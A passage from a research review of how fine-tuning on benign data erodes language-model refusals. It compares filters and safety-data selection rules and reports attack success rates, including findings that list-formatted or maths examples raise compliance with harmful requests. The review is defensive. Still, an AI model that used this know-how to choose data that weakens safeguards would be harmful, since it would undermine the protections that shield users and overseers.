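Their results don't support a ranking of languages by risk. When they used a gentler LoRA setting on Gemma 3 1B, compliance with English prompts rose to 44.1% after tuning on English, 44.8% after Hindi and 36.8% after Portuguese, although Portuguese had done more damage than English at the stronger setting. The models are also very small, and since each was tuned on a single language, the experiment doesn't show what a quota of, say, 20% Hindi would do.

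### The missing comparison

Literature searches found no study that compares random, similar, diverse and stratified subsets of the same task data on both capability and refusals. The studies of diversity and quotas described above measure only capability. Cao et al. and Hawkins et al. measure refusals but use whole datasets. Zeng et al. measure both after selection, but their pool contained refusals, so each selection rule also changed the amount of safety data.

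Related studies select safety data rather than task data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares random safety examples with examples stratified by type of harm, and *Pharmacist* (2025) compares how several ways of choosing safety examples affect harmfulness and task accuracy.

To fill the gap, an experiment would have to keep the number of refusals the same in every subset and run each selection rule several times. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed changed compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, which could easily hide the difference between two selection rules.

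## Removing harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

A small part of a dataset can cause much of the weakening in refusals, so a developer may be able to remove that part and keep the rest. Several research groups have built scores to identify these examples and filters to remove them before training. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of a harmless dataset has usually lowered the attack success rate and barely changed task scores. But the tuned model usually still complies with more harmful requests than it did before tuning, and nobody has established why the removed examples weaken refusals.

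### The 100 most damaging examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. They used a keyword filter to remove malicious prompts and safety examples from Alpaca and Dolly. They then searched the remaining examples for those whose effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat would be most similar to that of harmful training data. Their reference set contained ten requests for help with illegal activities, each paired with both an unsafe answer and refusals.

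They tried two ways of measuring likeness. The simpler one takes the model's hidden state at the end of each answer and keeps the examples with the highest cosine similarity to the unsafe pairs. The other uses gradients and the same first-order argument as LESS:

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{unsafe}} - g(z) \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient of example *z*, computed over the first ten tokens of the answer and scaled to length 1. The other two terms are average gradients, one for the unsafe answers and one for refusals of the same requests. A high score means a training step on *z* should make the unsafe answers more likely relative to the refusals.

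Subtracting similarity to the refusals matters because an unsafe answer and a refusal can respond to the same request, so a training example can resemble both. Suppose example A has a similarity of 0.30 to the unsafe answers and 0.35 to the refusals, while example B has 0.30 and 0.05. After the subtraction, A scores −0.05 and B scores 0.25. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by gradient similarity to unsafe answers alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to a slightly higher ASR than the 100 highest-ranked ones (53% against 47%). When they also subtracted similarity to the refusals, the lowest-ranked examples led to an ASR of 4% and the highest-ranked to 67%.

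| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples closest to unsafe answers by hidden state | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples with the highest gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

These percentages are the share of answers to the 520 AdvBench instructions that GPT-3.5 gave the maximum harmfulness score of 5, averaged over five runs. The share was 0% before fine-tuning and rose to 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful pairs. The 71% for Alpaca comes from selecting examples by their hidden states, although *Follow the Gradient* attributes it to selection by gradients.

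The gradient score was the more dependable of the two. On GSM8K, the hidden-state ranking came out backwards, with an ASR of 18% for the top 100 examples and 47% for the bottom 100. The gradient score ranked GSM8K correctly:

| 100 GSM8K examples | ASR | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0% | 18.4% |
| Highest gradient score | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| Random | 41.0% | 21.0% |
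| Lowest gradient score | 19.4% | 19.2% |

He et al. describe the three tuned models as similarly useful. The model with the lowest ASR also scored lowest on the 500-question test, but the gap of 1.8 points is only nine questions.

Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples shows that a score helps identify examples that weaken refusals. Removing them may still not help, because the other 52,000 examples in Alpaca could do the same damage more slowly. To test a filter, the developer has to remove the high-scoring examples and train on everything else.

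### Lists and mathematics

The top Alpaca examples ranked by hidden state were all lists, such as five ways to stay motivated. Those ranked by gradient score were more varied. Requests for lists made up 45 of the top 100 when the reference was illegal activities, and mathematics or unit conversions made up 32 when it was hate speech.

He et al. then tested these formats directly. Tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39%, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples of any kind. Rewriting the answers in random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front, raised the ASR from 13% to 56%.

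The rewriting experiment is the best evidence here because it kept the requests the same and changed only the form of the answers. Hsiung and colleagues had weakened the same model's refusals with a cluster of list requests and attributed the effect to the tight grouping of the examples, but the rewritten examples covered varied topics and weakened refusals about as much.

One possible reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to open with "1." may open its answer to a harmful request that way too, instead of with "I'm sorry". He et al. offer this only as a conjecture, but the answers they print from their tuned models are numbered lists, which is consistent with it.

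The result for mathematics is harder to generalise. Training on GSM8K rarely weakened refusals in Cao et al.'s tests, which used newer models and LoRA. He et al. updated all the weights of an older model and made five passes over the same 100 examples. Their attack success rate for random GSM8K examples also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

### Learning a weight for each example

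Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, built one of the first filters. It needs an aligned model, the dataset the developer wants to train on, and a second dataset of safe answers. Instead of comparing examples with a reference set, SEAL learns a weight for each one by solving two nested problems:

$$\min_{\omega} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); s_j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega) \, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

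The inner problem is to train a model on the *N* task examples *zᵢ*, each with weight σ*ᵢ*. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters ω, which set these weights, so that the trained model has the lowest possible loss on the *M* safe examples *sⱼ*.

Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every change to the example weights, so SEAL trains two copies of the model alongside the weights. One copy learns from the safe data and the weighted task data, and the other from the weighted task data alone. If a task example has a loss of 1.4 under the first copy and 1.0 under the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. At the end, the developer keeps the highest-weighted examples, typically the top 80%.

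The experiments used a version that saves memory by dropping the second copy and treating its loss as zero, so the gap is the first copy's loss. An example can therefore receive less weight because it is difficult, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

The main experiments mixed 22,000 potentially unsafe pairs from a red-teaming dataset with 90,000 ordinary instructions. SEAL removed a fifth of this data, about the same share as the potentially unsafe pairs, so a perfect filter could have removed nearly all of them. In a separate experiment, all the data was harmless and SEAL removed a tenth of it. In all the experiments, a stronger model compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on the full data, so a win rate of 50% is a tie.

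| Base of comparison: tuning on all the data | Random removal | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth unsafe: harmful requests | 56.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth unsafe: ordinary instructions | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Merlinite-7B, a fifth unsafe: harmful requests | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Merlinite-7B, a fifth unsafe: ordinary instructions | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmless data: harmful requests | 53.5 | 52.6 |
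| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmless data: ordinary instructions | 48.8 | 49.8 |

SEAL clearly helped when the training data contained unsafe pairs. Adding 2% to 3% safety data, the main alternative to filtering, gave similar win rates on harmful requests (64 for Llama 3 and 63 for Merlinite), and combining it with SEAL did best. When the training data was harmless, removing examples at random did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests.

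The choice of safe data may explain part of the weak result. In the harmless experiment, Shen and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca as the safe dataset. Training on Alpaca itself weakens refusals, so a low loss on it is weak evidence that a model refuses. A set of refusals would have been a more natural target.

### Scores from hidden states

Later filters avoid the extra training. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to hidden states and asked which layer to read them from. Their method, LARF, needs the aligned model and two small sets of prompts. One set has 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill time", and the other has 100 harmful requests, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal.

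LARF first scales each layer's weights up and then down by 10% or 20%, and counts how many of the 110 harmless requests the model refuses. It uses the layer whose scaling changes this count most, which was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. LARF then takes that layer's hidden state at the end of each training example's answer. The example's score is the hidden state's cosine similarity to the average for unsafe answers minus its cosine similarity to the average for refusals.

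This fixed many of the problems with hidden-state scores. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B started with an ASR of 3.5%. Tuning it on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 18.5%, tuning on the 1,000 that LARF ranked highest raised it to 39%, and tuning on the 1,000 ranked lowest reduced it to 0%. If Alpaca's own refusals were still in the pool, LARF would rank them near the bottom, which could explain why the lowest-ranked examples made the model safer than it was originally.

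LARF had a smaller effect when used as a filter. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical and mathematics data and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table compares this with random selection, using the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that tuned models often answer.

| ASR, random → LARF | Programming | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
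| Llama 3 8B | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.3% → 28.8% | 18.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% → 10.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.8% → 20.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

LARF never raised the attack success rate, but five of the nine changes were under one point. The clear reductions were on programming data and, for Qwen, medical data. Task scores stayed within a point of the random baseline, so filtering caused almost no loss of capability.

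In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found, like Cao and colleagues, that tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but are more likely to comply. They therefore designed their filter to measure how far each training example would push a model towards compliance.

DataShield starts from 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. At each layer, it averages the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and subtracts the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers. The result is a compliance direction *v*. To choose a layer, it calculates what share of the variation along *v* lies between the two kinds of answer instead of within them. If the variation between them is 8 and the variation within them is 2, the share is 0.8. DataShield uses the layer with the highest share, and scores each training example there:

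$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y_{\text{data}}) - h(y_{\text{model}})\big) \cdot v$$

Here *h* is the average hidden state of an answer, *y*_data is the answer in the dataset, and *y*_model is the answer the model would have written. An example scores highly if its answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating an answer to every prompt would take too long, so DataShield uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of *h*(*y*_model).

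Zhang and colleagues removed the top 20% from 10,000 examples of Alpaca or Dolly and tested the tuned models on DirectHarm4:

| Model and data | ASR before tuning | All 10,000 | After LARF | After DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
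| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% |

These reductions are much larger than LARF's on specialised data, perhaps because general instructions do more damage to begin with. Four of the six filtered models still complied with at least 30% of the requests. The table has no random-removal control, but using GradSafe, an older gradient score, to remove 20% of the data lowered the ASR by at most 6 points in the first five rows. Having less data therefore probably explains little of DataShield's effect.

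The last row is less reliable. Its unfiltered results on three benchmarks are identical to results that the paper prints for Llama 3 with a different filter, which looks like a copying error. Comparisons with SEAL in both papers also need care. When the researchers tuned models on the 1,000 examples that SEAL ranked most harmful and on the 1,000 it ranked least harmful, the printed ASRs were the same or nearly the same in 35 of 36 cases. Separate training runs on opposite ends of a ranking are unlikely to agree that closely so often.

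Zhang and colleagues don't report task scores, so DataShield's effect on capability is unknown. Their filter gives low scores to short, closed tasks, so a developer who removes the highest-scoring 20% of examples may lose many of the long, open-ended answers that help a general assistant.

### Removing tokens instead of examples

Removing a whole example also discards whatever it would have taught the model about the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, looked instead for the individual tokens that make a model less safe when it is trained on them. They compared a tuned model's predictions, token by token, with those of the original model and a model deliberately tuned on harmful data. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens of an answer, though some later tokens also showed large shifts. Leaving the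 first five tokens of every answer out of the loss made the model safer but worse at the task.

Their method, TOSS, chooses the tokens to leave out. It needs a set of harmful pairs and a set of good task examples, and tunes one copy of the model on each. The score of a token is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful model:

$$\text{score}(y_j) = -\log p_{\text{task}}(y_j) + \log p_{\text{harmful}}(y_j)$$

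A token with probability 0.2 under the task model and 0.5 under the harmful model scores 1.61 − 0.69, or 0.92. One with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores −0.41. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and drops a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones from the loss. The model still reads these tokens as context for the rest of the answer, but it isn't trained to produce them. A second version, TOSS-Pro, repeatedly retrains the harmful model on high-scoring examples to improve the scores.

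Li and colleagues report that token-level selection gives better safety and task performance than sample-level selection on datasets with various shares of harmful data. Such mixtures are an easier test than purely harmless data, because a model tuned on harmful pairs should easily recognise other harmful pairs. Token-level selection does fit the list experiments, though, because if the damage comes from opening an answer with "1.", dropping that token might preserve refusals and keep the rest of the list.

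### Filtering nearly a million examples

The experiments so far filtered at most about 100,000 examples. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) applies a gradient filter to all 939,343 examples of Tülu 3, producing a dataset called SafeTulu.

The obstacle at this scale is the size of the gradients, so the researchers compute them only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. They compress the gradient of each layer to two vectors of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The similarity of a training example *z* and an unsafe answer *t* is then

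$$s(z, t) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(u(z) \cdot u(t)\big)\big(v(z) \cdot v(t)\big)$$

which equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients. The unsafe answers are 43,469 pairs from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The researchers sort these into clusters, score each Tülu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster centre, after adjusting for the length of the gradients, and remove the top 20%. Computing the gradients for Tülu took about an hour on eight GPUs.

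They then trained four models on the filtered data, with three random seeds each. The first test combined the harmful requests from JailbreakBench with adversarial prompts optimised against each model. As controls, they removed 20% of the data in three separate ways: at random, by an LLM judge's rating of how unsafe the text looked, and by He and colleagues' gradient score.

| ASR under optimised adversarial prompts | All data | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
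|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for every model. Removing examples at random made little difference to the small models, so their gains must come from the choice of examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 4.7 points and random removal lowered it by 2. The 2.7-point difference is about three requests in a hundred.

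A second test spread each harmful request over a conversation. SafeTulu again had the lowest ASR for all four models, but the reductions were smaller (3.0 to 6.7 points). The paper doesn't report how the models respond to plain harmful requests, which most of the other studies measure, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

The next table shows results on three of the six capability tests and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives the results of training on all the data, on a random 80% of it, and on SafeTulu.

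| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19.8 / 21.3 / 22.4 | 37.2 / 45.2 / 46.1 | 52.6 / 52.8 / 58.1 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 / 15.4 / 15.8 | 43.8 / 44.2 / 43.4 | 33.4 / 31.9 / 32.6 | 70.9 / 61.6 / 67.1 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 14.4 / 14.3 / 13.6 | 38.0 / 39.5 / 38.0 | 35.2 / 36.4 / 36.7 | 49.5 / 47.7 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 / 31.1 / 31.6 | 66.9 / 65.7 / 66.1 | 68.5 / 68.3 / 67.5 | 68.6 / 63.8 / 66.5 |

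Capability hardly changed, apart from some large gains for Qwen. These gains probably reflect unstable training on the full data, where Qwen's scores had standard errors of 7 to 8 points on IFEval and GSM8K. Removing examples at random also raised Qwen's IFEval score by 8 points.

SafeTulu's effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. Its refusal rates on harmless prompts were within 4 points of those from training on all the data. But three of the four models refused 2.7 to 5.5 points more of these prompts with SafeTulu than with random removal, so a little of the lower ASR may come from refusing more in general. All the versions refuse about half or more of these harmless prompts.

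### Safety examples among the removed data

The attack success rate fell even though the filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, Tülu's two explicit safety subsets. These rates are about twice the filter's average. A filter that removed only examples that weaken refusals should have left this data alone.

The score may have selected these refusals because, unlike He and colleagues' score, it doesn't subtract similarity to refusals. A refusal of a harmful request shares a topic with unsafe answers to similar requests, and that may be enough to put the refusal in the top 20%.

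It is less clear why removing these examples did no visible harm. The remaining 60% may have been enough to teach the models to refuse. The filter may also have removed the less useful examples. *Follow the Gradient* prints one pair of examples from WildJailbreak, in which the filter removed a one-line refusal and kept a refusal that gives a reason and offers a legal alternative. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts, and removing compliant answers to those could make a model refuse more.

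The LLM judge removed about as much of the two subsets as SafeTulu did (33% and 44%), but when the three small models were trained on the judge's selection, their ASR was much closer to what training on the full data gave. Removing many safety examples therefore doesn't lower the ASR by itself. SafeTulu's advantage must come from which safety examples it removed, or from the other examples it removed.

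The filter also stops working if it removes too much. With Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data lowered the ASR from 38.0% to 35.0%, removing 10% lowered it to 33.7%, and removing 20% lowered it to 30.3%, but with 40% removed it was 39.0%. The researchers suggest that at 40% the filter had run out of damaging examples and was removing data that support safety. They tested this on only one model, so a developer with a different dataset would have to find the right share to remove again.

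### What the filters remove

LARF and DataShield mostly flag examples with long, open-ended answers. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest, between 516 and 872 had point-by-point answers, depending on the model, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. Answers in these 1,000 examples were about two and a half times as long as average. In Dolly, DataShield gave high scores to brainstorming and open questions and low scores to classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage. Cao and colleagues likewise found that general instructions weakened refusals far more often than exam questions did.

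SafeTulu's filter removed different kinds of examples. It removed simple requests to write a Python function more often than other examples from the same subset, and problems involving calculus less often. In one mathematics subset, examples in which the code had failed with an error message were 1.7 times as common among the removed data. In another, it tended to remove word problems that involve tracking quantities through a story and keep those that involve setting up equations. The removed examples were clearly shorter in six of the eleven largest subsets, and longer in two.

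The researchers suggest that direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". They haven't run the obvious test, which would be to remove only the failed code or only the story problems and retrain.

A pattern in the selected examples may also come from the scoring method. Unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, so a score based on the difference between them could pick out answers simply because they are long. Similarly, SafeTulu's filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, but this is not evidence that English data are riskier, since the cause may be that its unsafe reference answers are in English. Of these studies, only He and colleagues' rewriting experiment changed a suspected feature and measured the effect.

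Some of the "harmless" examples are also not quite harmless. One of DataShield's top-ranked examples from Dolly explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. This may be why Llama Guard, a moderation model that scores only the text, was good at finding Dolly examples that weaken refusals. Tuning Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe gave an ASR of 83% on DirectHarm4, compared with 82% for the examples selected by LARF, 91% for those selected by DataShield and 37% for a random 1,000. On Alpaca, the examples Llama Guard rated most unsafe gave 44%, not far above the 37% for random examples. A content filter may be a useful first step for some datasets, but it can't replace scores that measure an example's effect on the model.

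### Scoring with one model and training another

A filter is more practical if a small model can score the data once for many others. SafeTulu provides the best evidence that this is possible, because Qwen 3 0.6B scored the data for four other models. Three of them come from different families, and the largest has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen 3 0.6B.

He and colleagues tested whether their most damaging examples carry over, though not whether removing them does. They tuned three other aligned models on the 100 Alpaca examples that they had chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat:

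| ASR after tuning on 100 Alpaca examples | Random | Chosen by hidden state | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The effect was weaker outside the Llama 2 family but still present.

SEAL's weights also transferred to another model, but they beat random selection only when most of the data was kept. Shen and colleagues learned the weights with Pythia 2.8B or Phi-3-mini and used them to filter data for Merlinite-7B. Keeping 80% of the data raised the win rate on safety tests by 16 to 19 points over no filtering, compared with 5 points for a random 80%. Keeping 20% raised it by 14 to 15 points, and a random 20% did just as well. Learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as tuning Merlinite on all the data, which took 16.

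There is less evidence for the other filters. Li and colleagues tested LARF on three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, using medical data, but they don't say which model scored the examples. The attack success rate fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5 72B and by less than 1 point for the other two. Zhang and colleagues tested DataShield only on models that had scored their own data. TOSS builds its two reference models from the model it will protect.

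Transfer between models can also fail badly. In one experiment, *Follow the Gradient* studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It measured how often an insecure-code example had a gradient closer to the models' harmful answers than a similar secure-code example did. Chance is 50%. For a tuned Mistral model, the rate was 87% with its own harmful answers and 83% with those of a tuned Qwen model. For the Qwen model, the rate was 60% with its own answers but only 25% with Mistral's, which means the secure-code example was usually closer. Before the insecure-code training, neither model's rate was much above chance.

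## Choosing which safety examples to add

Filtering the task data usually prevents only part of the damage to refusals, so developers often add safety examples as well. They can't safely take just any examples from a public safety dataset, because some of these datasets include answers that comply with harmful requests. Adding only refusals avoids most of this danger. Choosing carefully among the refusals seems to help a little more, most clearly when developers add only about 100 to 150 of them.

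### Four types of safety example

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of sampling rules in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, which also circulates as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They mixed 50 to 1,000 safety examples into 20,000 pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture with LoRA. The safety examples came from a pool of 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had built by turning harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset into instructions and having a language model write safe answers.

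The second title mentions forgetting, but Llama 2 7B probably had no refusals to forget. The researchers refer to the model as Llama 2 7B, not Llama-2-Chat, and its score is close to that of a base model. With 50 random safety examples, it scored 2.16 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. In a side experiment with the same number of examples, base Llama 3 scored 2.09 and the aligned Llama-3-Instruct scored 1.28. The main experiment therefore measures how well safety examples teach refusals to a model that lacks them.

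Although every answer in the pool is supposed to be safe, only some are refusals. Pham and colleagues used a moderation model called WildGuard to sort the examples into four types:

| Type | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful instruction | Outline steps to steal from Starbucks | Declines and suggests legal ways to get what the user wants |
| Safe answer to a harmful instruction | Research religions with customs that others find intolerable | Lists controversial practices and urges respect |
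| Refusal of a harmless instruction | Research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky | Warns against robbery instead of describing the laws |
| Ordinary answer to a harmless instruction | Demonstrate how to cook something | Asks what the user would like to cook |

They added 50 random examples of one type at a time and repeated the test ten times. Refusals of harmful instructions consistently reduced harmfulness the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same. This is unsurprising because the test prompts are harmful requests and these examples show the model how to refuse them.

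### Sampling by type of harm

Pham and colleagues compared random sampling with three rules that sort the pool by type of harm and take the same number of examples from each category. The three rules differ in how they assign examples to categories and in which examples they take from each.

Stratified sampling has a language model label each example with one or more types of harm, then draws at random within each category.

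Centroid-based sampling uses the same labels but takes the most typical examples. It averages the embeddings *E*(*d*) of all the examples *D*ⱼ in category *j*, then scores each example by its cosine similarity to that average:

$$\bar{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D_j|} \sum_{d \in D_j} E(d), \qquad \text{score}_j(x, y) = \cos\big(E(x, y), \bar{v}_j\big)$$

If a category has three examples with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their average is about (0.6, 0.53). Their cosine similarities to that average are 0.75, almost 1 and 0.66, so the rule selects (0.8, 0.6) first.

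Similarity-based sampling needs no labels for the pool. For each category, it takes a reference set *B*ⱼ from BeaverTails, a large public dataset of questions and answers labelled by type of harm. It then averages a candidate's cosine similarity to the references:

$$\text{score}_j(x, y) = \frac{1}{|B_j|} \sum_{b \in B_j} \cos\big(E(b), E(x, y)\big)$$

The rule assigns each candidate to the category where it scores highest, then keeps the top scorers in each category. When all the reference vectors have length 1, this ranks candidates within a category in the same order as their cosine similarity to the centre of that category's references. The rule is therefore a centroid rule whose centres come from another dataset. It measures similarity to a type of harm, whereas Hsiung and colleagues measured how closely safety examples resemble the task data.

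Each rule also has a version that samples only refusals of harmful instructions.

### Results with 50 to 1,000 examples

A reward model scored the harmfulness of the tuned models' answers to 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37. The table shows the average under each selection rule, with confidence intervals where the researchers repeated the sampling.

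| Safety examples added | Random | Similarity | Stratified | Centroid | Similarity, refusals only | Stratified, refusals only | Centroid, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.04 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.91 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.39 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.29 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.20 |
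| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.61 |

At 150 examples, every rule beat random sampling, and stratified refusals did best, with a lead of 0.29 over random sampling. At 1,000 examples, that lead was 0.04. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable because the pool has only 2,483 examples, so even two random selections of 1,000 share about 400.

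The intervals for stratified refusals and random sampling are clearly separate only at 100 and 150 examples, but stratified refusals had the lower average at all seven budgets tested. They also had the lower average on SALAD-Bench, a second test that uses adversarial prompts. The attack success rate on SALAD-Bench was about 58% without safety data. With 150 examples, it fell to 27.4% for random sampling and 20.4% for stratified refusals, and with 1,000 it fell to 7.1% and 6.3%. Stratified refusals are probably better, but the advantage is small once a developer adds several hundred examples.

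The similarity and centroid results are harder to trust because each comes from a single selection. When the budget rose from 100 to 150, the score for similar refusals got slightly worse, while every other rule improved by at least 0.28. A difference of 0.1 between two single runs may therefore mean little. Centroid sampling also lost its early advantage, and at 1,000 examples it was slightly worse than random sampling.

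The number of examples mattered more than the rule used to choose them. With 250 random examples, the model scored 0.95, better than it did with 150 examples chosen by any rule. A developer with more safety data could simply add another hundred random examples, although larger amounts also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from stratifying and how much from using only refusals. At 100 examples, stratifying the whole pool barely helped (1.82 against 1.84 for random sampling), while restricting it to refusals lowered the score to 1.59. At 150 and 250, the two steps contributed about equally. A random sample of refusals would help separate the two effects, but the researchers don't include one in their harmfulness comparison.

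The side experiment suggests that stratified examples also work better than random ones for aligned models. With 100 examples, Llama-3-Instruct scored 0.70 with stratified refusals and 0.83 with random examples. Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.97 and 1.09, respectively. Pham and colleagues don't report these models' scores before tuning or after tuning without safety data, so it is unknown how much lost safety the examples restored.

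The abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data, but the second figure should be 0.5%. The 41% matches the result for 100 similar refusals, which lowered the harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39, and 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. An increase of 0.05% would be ten examples, fewer than the researchers tested. Adding 100 randomly chosen safety examples reduced harmfulness by 22%, so more than half of the 41% reduction came from having safety examples at all.

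### Refusals that the model lacks

Pham and colleagues' rules choose the same examples whatever model the developer is tuning. *DataRx*, from August 2026, instead looks for harmful prompts that the model doesn't yet refuse. The paper argues that training on a refusal teaches the model little if it would have refused anyway.

The researchers first tested this idea by sending an aligned model harmful prompts from Aegis, another public safety dataset. They sorted the prompts into "easy" ones, which the model refused, and "hard" ones, which it answered unsafely. They then gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. For all three models they tested, training on the hard prompts led to a lower attack success rate than training on the easy ones. Using identical answers isolates the effect of the prompts, though hard prompts may also differ from easy ones in topic or wording.

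*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives more mixed support. Its 8-billion-parameter model complied with 2.1% of adversarial prompts after training on the hardest safety prompts and 3.1% after training on random ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, random prompts did slightly better (0.9% against 1.1%). When the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts, hard prompts did better than random ones for both the 8-billion-parameter model (5.1% against 7.9%) and the 3-billion-parameter model (3.4% against 6.8%).

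A random sample may include few difficult cases. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a method that generates its own safety data, unsafe responses typically make up less than 10% of the generated set. GR-SAP therefore takes equal numbers of difficult and easy cases when enough difficult ones are available.

DataRx replaces the division into easy and hard with a continuous score. It needs 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. At each layer *l*, it averages the hidden states at the end of the refusals to get a centre *r*ₗ, and does the same with the compliant answers to get *c*ₗ. The refusal score of any prompt *x* with answer *y* is then

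$$s_l(x, y) = \cos\big(h_l(x, y), r_l\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x, y), c_l\big)$$

where *h*ₗ is the hidden state at the end of the answer. A high score means the answer looks more like a refusal than like compliance. For each safety example, the model also writes its own answer, and DataRx compares the two over all *L* layers:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[ s_l(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - s_l(x, y_{\text{model}}) \big]$$

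DataRx keeps the refusals with the highest scores. DataShield takes nearly the reverse approach, removing task examples whose answers are more compliant than the model's own.

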